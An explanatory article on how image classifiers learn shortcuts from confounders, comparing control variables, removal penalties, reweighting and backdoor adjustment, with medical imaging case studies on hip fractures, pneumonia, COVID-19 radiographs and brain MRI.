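# Supplying Known Confounders to Image Models to Prevent Shortcut Learning

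## Confounders, shortcuts and what it means to supply one

An image model is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a prediction, such as the species of an animal, the presence of a fracture, or a patient's risk of a disease. Developers train it on pictures already labelled with the right answer. Training adjusts the network to match those labels as closely as possible, and it can use any pattern that improves the match. Suppose older patients in the training data have a disease more often, and age shows in a scan. The network can then lower its error by estimating age from the scan and predicting the disease from age, without learning much about the disease itself.

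One remedy is to supply the confounder. Hospitals record patients' ages, so the developer can give the network each patient's age along with the scan. The age input then accounts for age's effect on the outcome, so the part of the network that processes the image no longer has to. Statisticians and economists do this routinely and call the added variable a *control variable*. In *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) find it surprising that deep learning has made so little use of the technique.

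### Sea turtles on a blue background

*Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) describes a classifier that has to distinguish photographs of sea turtles from those of tortoises. Sea turtles live in the sea, so most pictures of them have a blue background, while tortoises appear against many different backgrounds. Ordinary training will probably produce a network that relies on the blue, whereas a marine biologist would look at the feet or the shell.

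The blue background is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. If a sea turtle is on a beach, the background leads the network toward the wrong label. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) add in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* that shortcuts are easy for a network to represent, and that a network can rely on the background even when the animal alone would be enough for the best possible prediction.

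Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the task. A developer who wanted to sort animal pictures by habitat would treat the background as the evidence and the animal as the distraction. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes this point about water birds. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as those between animals and their habitats, from correlations that data collection creates, such as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on pictures of one class. A more representative sample would remove the correlation between signature and class, but not the one between animal and habitat.

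A *nuisance variable* affects the image or the label but is not what the developer wants the model to judge. The setting of a photograph, at sea or on land, is one example. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli and colleagues (2021) also use the background of animal photographs as an example, and attribute the problem to a relationship between nuisance and label that does not always hold. If half the pictures of each species came from the sea, the background would still be a nuisance variable, but it would not help predict the species.

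A *confounder*, usually written Z, is a variable associated with both the image and the label that distorts what the model learns about the relation between them. A nuisance variable becomes a confounder once it is correlated with both, as location is for the turtles. Authors define the term differently. In causal inference it means a common cause of two things, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping it for that meaning, because many machine-learning papers apply it to the shortcut feature itself. Pfeuffer and colleagues require that Z affect the outcome both directly and through the image. *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018) uses a broader definition, close to the one given at the start of this paragraph. It requires only that Z be correlated with the input and the label and explain at least part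 of the correlation between them.

### What happens when a variable is missing

*Omitted variable bias* is the error that arises when a model credits the effect of a missing variable to the variables it does have. Landeiro and Culotta go through the simplest case. Suppose that the outcome really follows

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + noise,

and that z itself goes along with x, so that z = δ₀ + δ₁x + noise. Somebody who fits y on x alone has in effect substituted the second equation into the first, and the coefficient on x comes out as β₁ + β₂δ₁ instead of β₁. The bias is β₂δ₁, the strength of the link between z and the outcome times the strength of the link between z and x. If either is zero the bias disappears. A variable that affects the outcome but has nothing to do with the image does no damage to the image's coefficient, and neither does one that shows in every image but has no effect on the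 outcome. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove a general version for neural networks.

Location in the turtle example and age in the patient example are different kinds of confounder. A sea turtle on a beach is still a sea turtle, so β₂ would be zero for a model that could identify the animal perfectly from the image. A real network still relies on the blue, because blue is easier to detect than flippers or because some of the pictures are blurred. Age, however, may raise the risk of a disease even between two patients whose scans look the same. If it does, a model without age will misjudge the image's contribution, however well it detects what the scan shows. Makar and colleagues assume a confounder like location, which is correlated with the label but neither causes it nor results from it, whereas Pfeuffer and colleagues work with confounders like age. Some disagreements between methods stem from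 this difference.

### Supply it, remove it, or rebalance the data

A developer who has recorded the confounder Z can supply it to the model as a control variable. The model then has one term for the image and one for Z, and training estimates both together. The image term is the *direct effect* of the image, which is what the image contributes after the model has accounted for Z's contribution.

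*Removal methods* instead try to make the model's features or predictions carry no information about Z, or at least have no correlation with it. Some add a penalty during training, and others subtract the part that Z explains after training. A model with no trace of sea or land in it cannot use the blue. But removal causes a problem when Z affects what the model ought to look at. Ageing changes the brain, for example, and some of those changes may in turn make a disease more likely. This part of the image's contribution is the *mediated effect*, and what remains of the direct effect after subtracting it is the *residual effect*. Removal takes out the mediated effect too. Pfeuffer and colleagues observe that this may be right where the concern is fairness, but that in medicine the discarded part can carry causal information.

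Rebalancing changes the data and leaves the model alone. Take 1,000 photographs, half of them of sea turtles and half of tortoises, with 450 of the turtles and 50 of the tortoises at sea. Makar and colleagues give each example the weight

P(y) P(z) / P(y, z),

which is the frequency that its combination of label and nuisance would have if the two were independent, divided by the frequency that it does have. A turtle at sea gets 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. A turtle on land gets 0.25/0.05, or 5, and so counts nine times as much. In the weighted data a blue background no longer predicts the species. Subsampling is the cruder version: discard pictures until all four combinations are equally common, which here leaves 200 of the 1,000. Landeiro and Culotta warn about that loss, and about how badly the method scales as confounders multiply. Weighting keeps every picture but leans heavily on the 100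 unusual ones, so its results vary a good deal with the luck of the sample. And if nobody ever photographed a turtle on land, there is nothing to weight up.

Makar and colleagues combine these by weighting the data first and then adding a removal penalty. They show that the penalty without the weights would give a biased model. In the original turtle photographs, for example, flippers go with the sea, so penalizing any trace of the sea also penalizes flippers. In the weighted photographs the two are independent, so the network can keep flippers while losing the sea.

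### Predicting with a supplied confounder

After removal by a training penalty, or after rebalancing, the developer has a model that takes an image and nothing else. A model with Z among its inputs needs a value of Z for every new picture, and this leaves a second choice. One option is to enter the actual value: the patient is 71, so enter 71. The other is to average over the confounder (also called marginalisation), which means predicting once for every value that Z can take and weighting the predictions by how common each value is:

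P(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z)

Here x is the image, y the label, and the sum runs over the values z. Suppose that for one photograph the network gives "sea turtle" a probability of 0.9 when the location is set to sea and 0.5 when it is set to land, and that half the training images come from each location. The averaged prediction is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, regardless of where the photograph was taken.

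The formula comes from causal inference, where it is called backdoor adjustment. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) cites it from Judea Pearl's textbook *Causality*. Landeiro and Culotta brought it to text classifiers in 2016 in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*.

The formula above differs in one factor from the ordinary rule for averaging over a variable. The ordinary rule weights each value z by P(z|x), its probability given the picture, and so gives the same prediction as a model without Z. A blue background makes "at sea" more likely, so the old association returns. Weighting by P(z) instead gives every picture the same mixture of sea and land. Pearl uses a special notation for the left-hand side to distinguish the two quantities, and the plain P(y|x) above is a convenient abuse of notation.

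### A worked example

Let S stand for the relevant content of the image, the thing that an expert would look at, boiled down to a single number. Let S and Z both have mean 0 and variance 1, let their correlation in the training data be 0.5, and let the outcome be exactly

Y = S + Z.

There is no noise, the model sees S perfectly, and it has as much training data as it needs.

A model without Z predicts Y from S alone. When S is 1, Z is on average 0.5, so Y is on average 1.5, and the model learns Y = 1.5 S. The true contribution of S is 1, so the extra 0.5 is omitted variable bias. This matches the product formula, β₂δ₁ = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

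A model with both inputs learns Y = S + Z, which is correct. If the developer then averages over Z, whose mean is 0, the prediction becomes S. If the developer enters the actual value, it stays S + Z. (Averaging with P(z|x) would put 0.5 S in place of Z and give 1.5 S again.)

In new data, the correlation r between S and Z may differ from 0.5. The first model is then wrong by Z − 0.5 S, which has mean square 1.25 − r. The averaged model is wrong by Z, which has mean square 1 whatever r is. The model with the actual value of Z is never wrong. If Z stops affecting the outcome, so that Y = S, the first model is wrong by 0.5 S, the averaged model is exactly right, and the model with the actual value is wrong by Z.

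| Mean squared error | Z omitted (predicts 1.5 S) | Z included, averaged over (predicts S) | Z included, actual value used (predicts S + Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training, correlation 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation becomes −0.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Z no longer affects Y | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

No choice is best in every row. When nothing changes, averaging is the worst of the three, because the omitted-variable model uses a correlation that still holds. Averaging becomes better than omitting Z only when r falls below 0.25, half its training value, since 1.25 − r then exceeds 1. Landeiro and Culotta saw the same pattern in a real task, predicting a Twitter user's city with gender as the confounder. The stronger of their two versions of averaging was about 2 points less accurate than an ordinary classifier when the association was the same in training and testing, and about 20 points more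 accurate when the two differed most. Averaging is therefore worthwhile only if one expects a large change in the association.

Entering the actual value does at least as well as the alternatives in every row but the last. There the model still adds Z to its prediction, although the old association no longer holds. If the effect of Z reversed, so that Y = S − Z, the error would be 4, against 1 for averaging. Landeiro and Culotta give the example of a training set for detecting smokers in which 90% of the women and 50% of the men smoke because of how the data were collected. Among the users the classifier is later applied to, only 10% of the women smoke. They use the example to argue against classifiers that pick up gender from the text, but a classifier with each user's gender as an explicit input would do no better, because it would still rely on the 90% rate from training.

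### Two kinds of confounding shift

A *confounding shift* is a change, between training and use, in how the confounder is associated with the label or with the relevant image content. The last two rows of the table show one shift of each kind. When the correlation goes from 0.5 to −0.5, only Z's association with the image content changes, and its effect on the outcome stays the same. When Z stops affecting Y, its contribution to the label changes, but its association with the image content can stay the same.

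Landeiro and Culotta define confounding shift as any change in P(Y|Z), the distribution of the label for each value of the confounder. This definition covers both kinds of shift and does not distinguish them. Y has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with Z both when r is −0.5 and Y = S + Z, and when r is still 0.5 and Y = S. A developer who tabulated the new outcomes by age would get the same summary in both cases, yet entering the actual age gives an error of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Distinguishing them requires either labelled images from the new setting or some knowledge of why Z and the label are associated. An association between age and diagnosis will probably hold at other hospitals if age raises the risk of the disease through biology, but probably not if it arises because one hospital refers its older patients to a particular clinic.

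So each choice is a bet on what will stay the same:

- Leaving Z out is safe only if the whole relation between image and label stays put, including the part of it that runs through Z.
- Using the actual value assumes that Z's effect on the label, for a given image, is stable. The correlation between Z and the image content can then go anywhere. The developer also needs to have Z at prediction time.
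- Averaging assumes only that the image's own contribution is stable, and pays for this by ignoring whatever Z could have added. It does need a sensible P(z). If the mean of Z rose to 1 while its effect on Y stayed the same, predictions that used the old distribution would be too low by 1 throughout, and the error would go from 1 to 2. Pfeuffer and colleagues suggest putting in the new distribution of Z where one knows it, which in this case brings the error back to 1.

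Much of the work on removal and rebalancing relies on a related assumption. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) follows Makar and colleagues in assuming that the relation between nuisance and label varies from place to place, while the relation between the label and the relevant content stays fixed. A model that uses only the relevant content then has the same error everywhere. This assumption fits the turtle example, but it fits confounders like age less well, as the worked example shows. Nobody records S, so in practice a developer can only balance Z against the label. If weighting makes Y and Z independent while Y keeps its training variance of 3, then S, which is Y − Z, becomes negatively correlated with Z, and a model that sees only S learns 0.75 S. The correction therefore understates the image's contribution, which omitting Z had exaggerated.

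### When the image also shows Z

The worked example leaves out the fact that a real image usually shows Z as well as S. Age is visible in a brain scan, and the sea is visible in a photograph of a turtle. If the image reveals Z completely, a model without Z as an input infers Z from the pixels and learns S + Z instead of 1.5 S. Its errors are then 0, 0 and 1, as in the right-hand column.

Supplying Z does not automatically prevent this. The network now has two copies of the same variable, one in the pixels and one in the extra input, and the training data cannot determine how to divide the weight between them. The fit is perfect whether the supplied copy gets all the weight, half of it or none. Averaging neutralises only the supplied copy's share, so an even split leaves S + 0.5 Z, with half the shortcut still in place. Real images mostly encode Z imperfectly, which gives the data some information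 for separating the two copies. In simulations by Pfeuffer and colleagues, the estimate of the image's direct effect took more data to settle the more strongly the image reflected the confounder, and it never settled when the image encoded the confounder perfectly.

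## Hip fracture radiographs: finding out which variables a model uses

A developer can supply a confounder only after identifying it, and a hospital records far more about an image than the patient's age. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) examined 19 such variables at one hospital system. The paper's fracture detector scored moderately well on the usual measure but had learned almost nothing about fractures. The test that exposed this problem works on any network, including ones newer than the paper's.

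The dataset contains 23,602 hip radiographs of 9,024 patients from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, taken between 2008 and 2016 on 12 scanners. About 3% showed a fracture, according to labels that a language-processing program extracted from the radiologists' notes. Five of the 19 variables describe the patient: age, sex, body mass index, and whether the patient reported pain or a recent fall. The other 14 describe how the hospital produced and handled the image, including the scanner's model and manufacturer, the department, the technician, the waiting time, and whether the doctor marked the order as a priority. These could become confounders because a doctor who suspects a fracture may order an urgent image, and the emergency department may have its own scanner.

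The image model's *backbone*, the part that turns an image into a list of features, was Inception-v3, a network already trained on everyday photographs. Badgeley and colleagues left it unchanged, shrank every radiograph to 299 × 299 pixels to fit it, and condensed its 2,048 features into the ten combinations that varied most. They then fitted separate logistic regressions on those ten numbers to predict fracture and each of the 19 variables.

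All 20 regressions did better than chance, as measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for order priority, and 0.78 for fracture. The ten numbers therefore predicted whether a doctor had marked the order as urgent about as well as they predicted whether the hip was broken. Fifteen of the 19 variables were also associated with fracture across the whole dataset, and the other four were associated with it on at least one scanner.

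### Matching the test cases

None of this proves that the fracture model used the scanner or the priority flag, and the ordinary test could not show whether it did. Badgeley and colleagues tested the model on 5,970 radiographs of patients who were not in the training data, which guards against memorising individual patients. But these patients went through the same departments and scanners as the training patients, so any shortcut that worked in training also worked in the test.

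Suppose that 1,000 patients were imaged on an emergency scanner, 60 of them with fractures, and another 1,000 on a clinic scanner, 10 of them with fractures. A model that recognises only the scanner ranks every emergency image above every clinic image. Its AUC is the average of the share of fractures imaged on the emergency scanner (60 of 70, or 0.86) and the share of intact hips imaged on the clinic scanner (990 of 1,930, or 0.51). That average is 0.69, and it would be about the same on any new sample from the same hospital.

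The developer can then compare the same 70 fractures with only 70 intact hips, 60 from the emergency scanner and 10 from the clinic. The shares become 0.86 and 0.14, and the AUC falls to exactly 0.5. A model that detected broken bone would keep its AUC. This method is called *matching*. It resembles the subsampling in the previous section, but the developer applies it to the test data and does not change the model.

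Exact matches are hard to find when there are many variables, so Badgeley and colleagues computed an overall distance between patients and paired each fracture with the closest intact hip still available. Each resulting test set had a little over 400 radiographs, half of them with fractures.

| How the researchers chose the intact hips | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
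| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model was no better than chance. A developer who matched only on age and sex, which is the natural place to stop, would have concluded that the model was fine. The drop to 0.67 is harder to attribute because matching on symptoms also happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two most-used scanners. Some of the drop may therefore be due to the scanner and not to pain or falls.

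Matching may simply have made the test too hard, because the intact hips in a matched set belong to patients who resemble fracture patients, and some of them may have other damage that confuses a model. Badgeley and colleagues partly checked this by repeating the procedure on the predictions of a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, Australia. That model scored 0.99 against both randomly chosen and fully matched controls. The check is only partial because the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on.

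The Adelaide model differed from the New York model in almost every respect. A first network located the hip joint and cropped the image to it, and the classifier then took the cropped image at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The labels were more carefully curated, there were about twice as many training images, and 12% of them showed fractures. The New York model had only 572 fractures to learn from, and its images were shrunk so much that fine breaks may no longer have been visible. Any of these differences could explain why the Adelaide model learned to recognize fractures while the New York model relied on cues about the hospital. Badgeley and colleagues suspect that cropping helped, because marks that identify a scanner are often at the edge of the image.

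Matching works only for recorded variables, and it removes credit for the mediated effect. Losing that credit hardly matters when the task is to see whether a bone is broken today, but it would matter for a model that predicts future fractures from thinning bone. Age thins bone, so a test matched on age would hide part of what such a model had correctly learned.

### Adding the variables to the model

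Badgeley and colleagues also supplied the variables as inputs. They fitted one regression to these variables and the ten image numbers together, then evaluated it on the ordinary, unmatched test set.

| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 |
| Patient variables | 0.79 |
| Hospital variables | 0.89 |
| Image and patient variables | 0.86 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.87 |
| Image, patient and hospital variables | 0.91 |

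Hospital variables, such as the scanner and the order's priority, predicted fracture much better than the image did. Adding the image to the patient variables raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.86, but adding it to the hospital variables gave no improvement. Together with the result on matched patients, this suggests that the image mostly substituted for the hospital variables and helped only when they were missing.

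The rise from 0.87 to 0.91 in the last two rows fits this account less well. The researchers filled gaps in the recorded variables with estimates and grouped all but the three busiest technicians into one category, so the image may have carried a more complete version of the same information. It may also have carried some information about fractures, but too little for a test on 400 images to detect. And since the hospital variables did better alone (0.89) than with the patient variables added (0.87), differences of a few hundredths partly reflect how the models were fitted.

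Supplying the variables improved the predictions, but this does not show that it removed the confounders' influence from the image's part of the model. The scanner's model can be predicted from the image with an AUC of 1.00, so the pixels hold an almost perfect second copy of that confounder, and the combined model can rely on either one. On an unmatched test set, using the scanner by either route improves the combined model's score. To find out what the image term has learned, a developer would have to score it separately on matched patients.

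There is still a practical reason to put the variables inside the model. A radiologist who receives a risk score from an image model will combine it with what she knows about the patient, such as a recent fall. If the score already reflects the fall, she counts it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a naive Bayes model, which treats each piece of evidence as independent. Combining the image model's score with the patient variables gave an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for the regression that received all the inputs together. With the hospital variables included, the figures were 0.90 and 0.91. The gaps are small, though statistically significant, and naive Bayes is only a crude simulation of a radiologist.

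### Testing at other hospitals

Unlike matching, testing a model at a hospital that contributed no training data doesn't require a list of suspected confounders. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on chest radiographs from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana University's network.

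The reason was that pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861. A network could easily apply such a rule, since Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites. That network partly used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without them.

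The rule is useless within a single hospital, where the pneumonia model scored 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). The Indiana result is in line with these scores, and the 0.931 was the misleading one. Training on both hospitals may not have hurt, because models trained on only one of them did worse in Indiana, at 0.756 and 0.725. However, Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

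To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. Strengthening the association between hospital and disease, with pneumonia rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, raised the AUC to 0.899 at the two hospitals and lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

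In an extreme case from the COVID-19 pandemic, DeGrave and colleagues found that models learned to recognise the source of a radiograph when a dataset's positive and negative images came from different sources. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) recount that finding in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* and add a comparison of two models. The model that scored higher on its own test images did worse on outside data. It was trained on COVIDx, a popular public dataset, and had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images but between 0.57 and 0.61 on three outside datasets. The other model was trained on images from Henry Ford Health, where positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals over the same months. Its AUC was 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on outside data.

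A drop in performance at another hospital does not show which shortcut a model used. Zhang and colleagues suspected contrast and sharpness, which vary with the equipment, and built a detector for each. They took 46,894 radiographs without any disease, split them at random, altered the contrast (or the sharpness) of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart, so that it could learn only the alteration. They then checked that its AUC was near 0.5 on the Henry Ford data and near 1 after they added the alteration there. On COVIDx, the sharpness detector separated positive from negative cases with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detector did so with an AUC of 0.81. Both stayed close to 0.5 on the three outside datasets. This procedure can be used to examine a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it, but it finds only the cues that its designers thought of.

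Scores can also drop for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Mount Sinai's labels, for example, counted a case as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A worse problem is that a shortcut shared by every hospital causes no drop. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so tubes appear in many images labelled as collapsed lung. Zech and colleagues point out that a model could learn to detect the tube instead. Such a model might pass tests at any number of hospitals and still miss a collapsed lung in an emergency department patient who has not yet been treated.

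### Decoding a variable does not show that the model uses it

The most common check is *probing*. The developer freezes a trained network and fits a small model, usually linear, to predict a recorded variable from the network's features. If the probe succeeds, the features encode the variable. The hip study's regression to predict the scanner was a probe.

A probe can decode a variable from a network's features even if the network does not use that variable to make its prediction. The last layer, the linear step from features to prediction, may give no weight to the features that carry the variable. In the hip study, the backbone had learned its features from everyday photographs, so they would have encoded the scanner even if nobody had trained a fracture model on them. A variable can also be decodable merely because it correlates with the relevant content. In the previous section's worked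 example, the content S and the confounder Z had a correlation of 0.5. If a network's only feature is S, a linear probe will explain 25% of the variance in Z through that correlation alone.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) provide direct evidence in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on NIH chest radiographs, and probed them for age. In some runs they dropped images so that patients with effusion were about 11 years older on average than patients without it, and in others they balanced the ages. Among networks whose probes predicted age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, true and false positive rates changed by 1.6% per decade of patient age in those trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on skewed data.

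Their own method, *shortcut testing*, varies how strongly a network encodes the variable and measures how its errors change. They gave the network a second output that predicts age, and scaled the effect of that output on training. A positive scale makes the shared features encode age more strongly, and a negative scale makes them encode it less. They trained five networks at each of 25 scales, for a total of 125 per dataset. If the network uses age as a shortcut, its error rates should depend more on age as the encoding gets stronger.

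On the skewed data, the rank correlation between the probe's error and the unevenness of the error rates was −0.67, which means that networks encoding age less tended to be fairer. On the balanced data, there was no significant correlation. On the original data, where the age gap was only about three years, the correlation was −0.22, which Brown and colleagues count as evidence of a shortcut.

Brown and colleagues also applied the test to a network that diagnoses skin conditions. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and its sensitivity for acne was much lower in older patients. Yet the correlation was −0.18 and not significant, so they conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the lower sensitivity. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a correlation of −0.22, only slightly stronger, counted as a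 shortcut. The contrast between skewed and balanced data is far better evidence that the method works.

Shortcut testing requires training dozens of networks, and it detects a shortcut without measuring its size. It also depends on a particular definition of a shortcut. Brown and colleagues call the use of age a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, because age can be legitimate evidence of disease.

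*DeepRepViz* (Rane, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a tool for brain imaging, is meant to take less work. It starts with a linear probe, then compares the direction in feature space that predicts the variable with the direction that the last layer uses for its prediction. The "Con-score" is high only when the probe works well and the two directions line up, so features that the last layer does not use do not count. The Con-score was 0.35 for sex in a network that identified heavy drinkers from brain scans, and 0.3 for age in one that predicted how fast people complete a cognitive task.

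One of the paper's reviewers asked what would happen if the variable were a mediator instead of a confounder. The score would still flag it, as Rane and colleagues accepted in their reply. They wrote that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for a variable to be a confounder, and that it may equally indicate a feature the prediction ought to rely on. For example, in the network whose only feature is S, the direction that best predicts Z is S itself. The last layer also uses that direction, so Z gets a positive score even though the network does exactly what its developer wants. Knowledge of how the variables cause one another has to come from outside the network.

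*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 shortcut detectors in one software package and counts how many agree. On artificial features with no shortcut in them, three of the 13 detectors benchmarked raised a false alarm every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 detectors usable on those features to agree removed the false alarms. On features from seven networks applied to CheXpert, a public collection of chest radiographs, six to eight of the 13 detectors flagged sex as a possible shortcut. Without the three that always raised false alarms, three to five of the remaining ten flagged it.

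Agreement among detectors helps less than it might, because the package defines a shortcut as information about the sensitive variable that remains in the features once the label is known. This defines encoding, which most of the detectors test for in some form. Ten of them can therefore agree that a network encodes sex without any showing that its diagnoses depend on it. The preprint also confuses encoding with dependence in its account of the hip study. Badgeley and colleagues predicted the scanner perfectly from the image, but the preprint cites them for finding that the scanner predicted fracture perfectly.

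### Changing the image and watching the prediction

Changing a feature in the image tests more directly whether a model uses it than simpler checks do. Comparing a model's accuracy on patients with and without a pacemaker is inconclusive because those patients differ in many other ways. Heatmaps, which colour the regions that most influenced a prediction, need an expert to interpret them and may cover a shortcut and real evidence at once.

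The bluntest way to change an image is to mask part of it. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blacked out either the lungs or everything except the lungs in 93,203 chest radiographs from PadChest, a Spanish dataset. For all five conditions tested, networks trained on complete images did better on images without lungs than on images of only the lungs. When the researchers removed a whole rectangle around the lungs and trained new networks on what remained, the AUC was still at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A regression on birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60, so those three variables cannot account for all of the networks' performance. For glaucoma in retinal photographs, the results were as one would hope, with an AUC of 0.58 or lower without the optic disc, where doctors look for the disease, and 0.78 with only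 the disc.

The mask can itself become a cue. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the masks for only one class, the network trained on optic discs separated the classes perfectly, evidently from the size of the visible area. Some of the performance with the lungs masked may also be legitimate, because disease can show outside them, as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart between them. Masking also cannot remove cues present throughout the image, such as the contrast and sharpness that distinguished the COVIDx cases.

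*Counterfactual images* change one feature of an image and leave the rest the same. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) make them with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. To erase a pacemaker from a chest radiograph, they add noise to the image and then remove it gradually, steering each step toward what a separate classifier labels "no pacemaker". A mask confines the changes to a small region. They then run the diagnostic model on both versions. If its confidence changes a lot, it was using the pacemaker.

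Their method produces such images about 20 times faster than comparable earlier ones, which makes it practical to edit a whole test set. To validate the test, they trained classifiers on data in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the diseased patients had the suspect object. A sound test should show larger shifts as that share rises. The approach suits small, separate objects such as pacemakers and chest drains. It needs labelled examples of the object, and if the editing changes anything else, the developer will wrongly attribute the effect of that change to the object.

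Some variables don't require a generative model. Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, studied a network that marks safe and dangerous places to cut in videos of gallbladder removals. Surgeons keep their instruments and point the light where it is safe to cut, so the network could use either as a shortcut. If it relied on the instruments, it could mark the wrong place as safe when an inexperienced surgeon held an instrument there.

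To test the effect of lighting, the researchers brightened a patch inside the zone the network had marked as safe. On average, 5% of the pixels it had marked as dangerous switched to safe. To test the effect of the instruments, they searched 23 video fragments for pairs of frames in which the tools had moved but the background had not, and measured how far the two predictions overlapped, where 1 is a perfect match. The average overlap was 0.87, and the worst fragment scored 0.67. Some of the mismatch may not be an error, because a tool that moves also hides different tissue.

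The training and test images already came from 136 institutions in 37 countries, and surgeons everywhere hold their instruments where they intend to cut, so a test at another hospital would probably have revealed no problem. Protserov and colleagues then retrained the network with pictures of tools pasted at random positions, which raised the average overlap to 0.91. When they trained it with random lighting changes, the share of dangerous pixels that switched to safe fell to 1.5%. A network trained with both changes scored about the same as the original on the ordinary test images, which still contain the correlations that made the shortcuts work.

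## Brain scans: adding age to the last layer of a network

In the hip study, adding the patient and hospital variables to the model improved its predictions but did not show what the image term had learned. In an August 2026 preprint, Pfeuffer and colleagues propose a way to estimate the image term when the confounder is recorded, and they test it on brain scans. Their running example is predicting alcohol misuse from MRI. Misuse is more common among men, for social and behavioural reasons, and a network can distinguish men's brains from women's. A network given only scans may therefore assign a higher risk to any male-looking brain, including one that alcohol has not changed.

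Age causes the same problem throughout brain imaging. In *GeoSAE* (2026), which labels the internal features of brain-MRI models, nearly every feature looked related to Alzheimer's disease until the researchers adjusted for age, because both the features and the diagnosis are correlated with age.

### What a network learns without the confounder

Let X be the scan, Z the confounder and Y the outcome. Pfeuffer and colleagues assume that

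E[Y | X, Z] = b₀ + f_X(X) + f_Z(Z).

The left side is the average outcome among people with a given scan and a given value of Z. On the right, b₀ is the average outcome in the whole population, and f_X(X) and f_Z(Z) are the amounts that the scan and the confounder add to or subtract from it. Both functions average to zero over the population. f_X is the direct effect of the image and can be any function the network can represent.

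Now train a network on the scans alone. Its image term follows in three steps:

1. Training on squared error pushes the prediction for each scan toward the average outcome among people with that scan, E[Y | X].
2. Those people do not all have the same Z. Their average outcome is therefore the additive formula averaged over the values of Z that occur with that scan.
3. The scan is fixed in this average, so b₀ and f_X(X) stay as they are, and only f_Z(Z) changes.

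The result is

E[Y | X] = b₀ + f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) | X].

The network's image term is thus f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) | X], and the second part is the omitted variable bias. For each scan, the network adds the average effect of Z among people with similar scans. If being male adds 0.1 to the outcome and the scan reveals sex with certainty, the network adds 0.1 for every male brain.

This generalizes the product formula β₂δ₁ from the first section to nonlinear relationships. In that section's example, the outcome was Y = S + Z and the average Z for a given image content S was 0.5 S, so the formula gives S + 0.5 S = 1.5 S, as before. The bias also disappears here if Z has no direct effect on the outcome or if the scan contains no information about Z.

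### Direct, mediated and residual effects

Including Z in the model removes this bias, but the image term can still vary with Z through the mediated effect. Pfeuffer and colleagues define this effect as E[f_X(X) | Z], the image's average contribution among people with the same value of Z. The residual effect is the rest, f_X(X) − E[f_X(X) | Z].

Suppose the scans of 70-year-olds add 3 points to a risk score on average, and one 70-year-old woman's scan adds 5. Her direct effect is 5, of which 3 is mediated by age and 2 is residual. A doctor who wants to know how much risk the scan shows should use the direct effect, while a researcher who wants to know whether the brain is unusual for its age should use the residual. In the worked example, the average S for a given Z is 0.5 Z, so the direct effect S splits into a mediated part, 0.5 Z, and a residual part, S − 0.5 Z.

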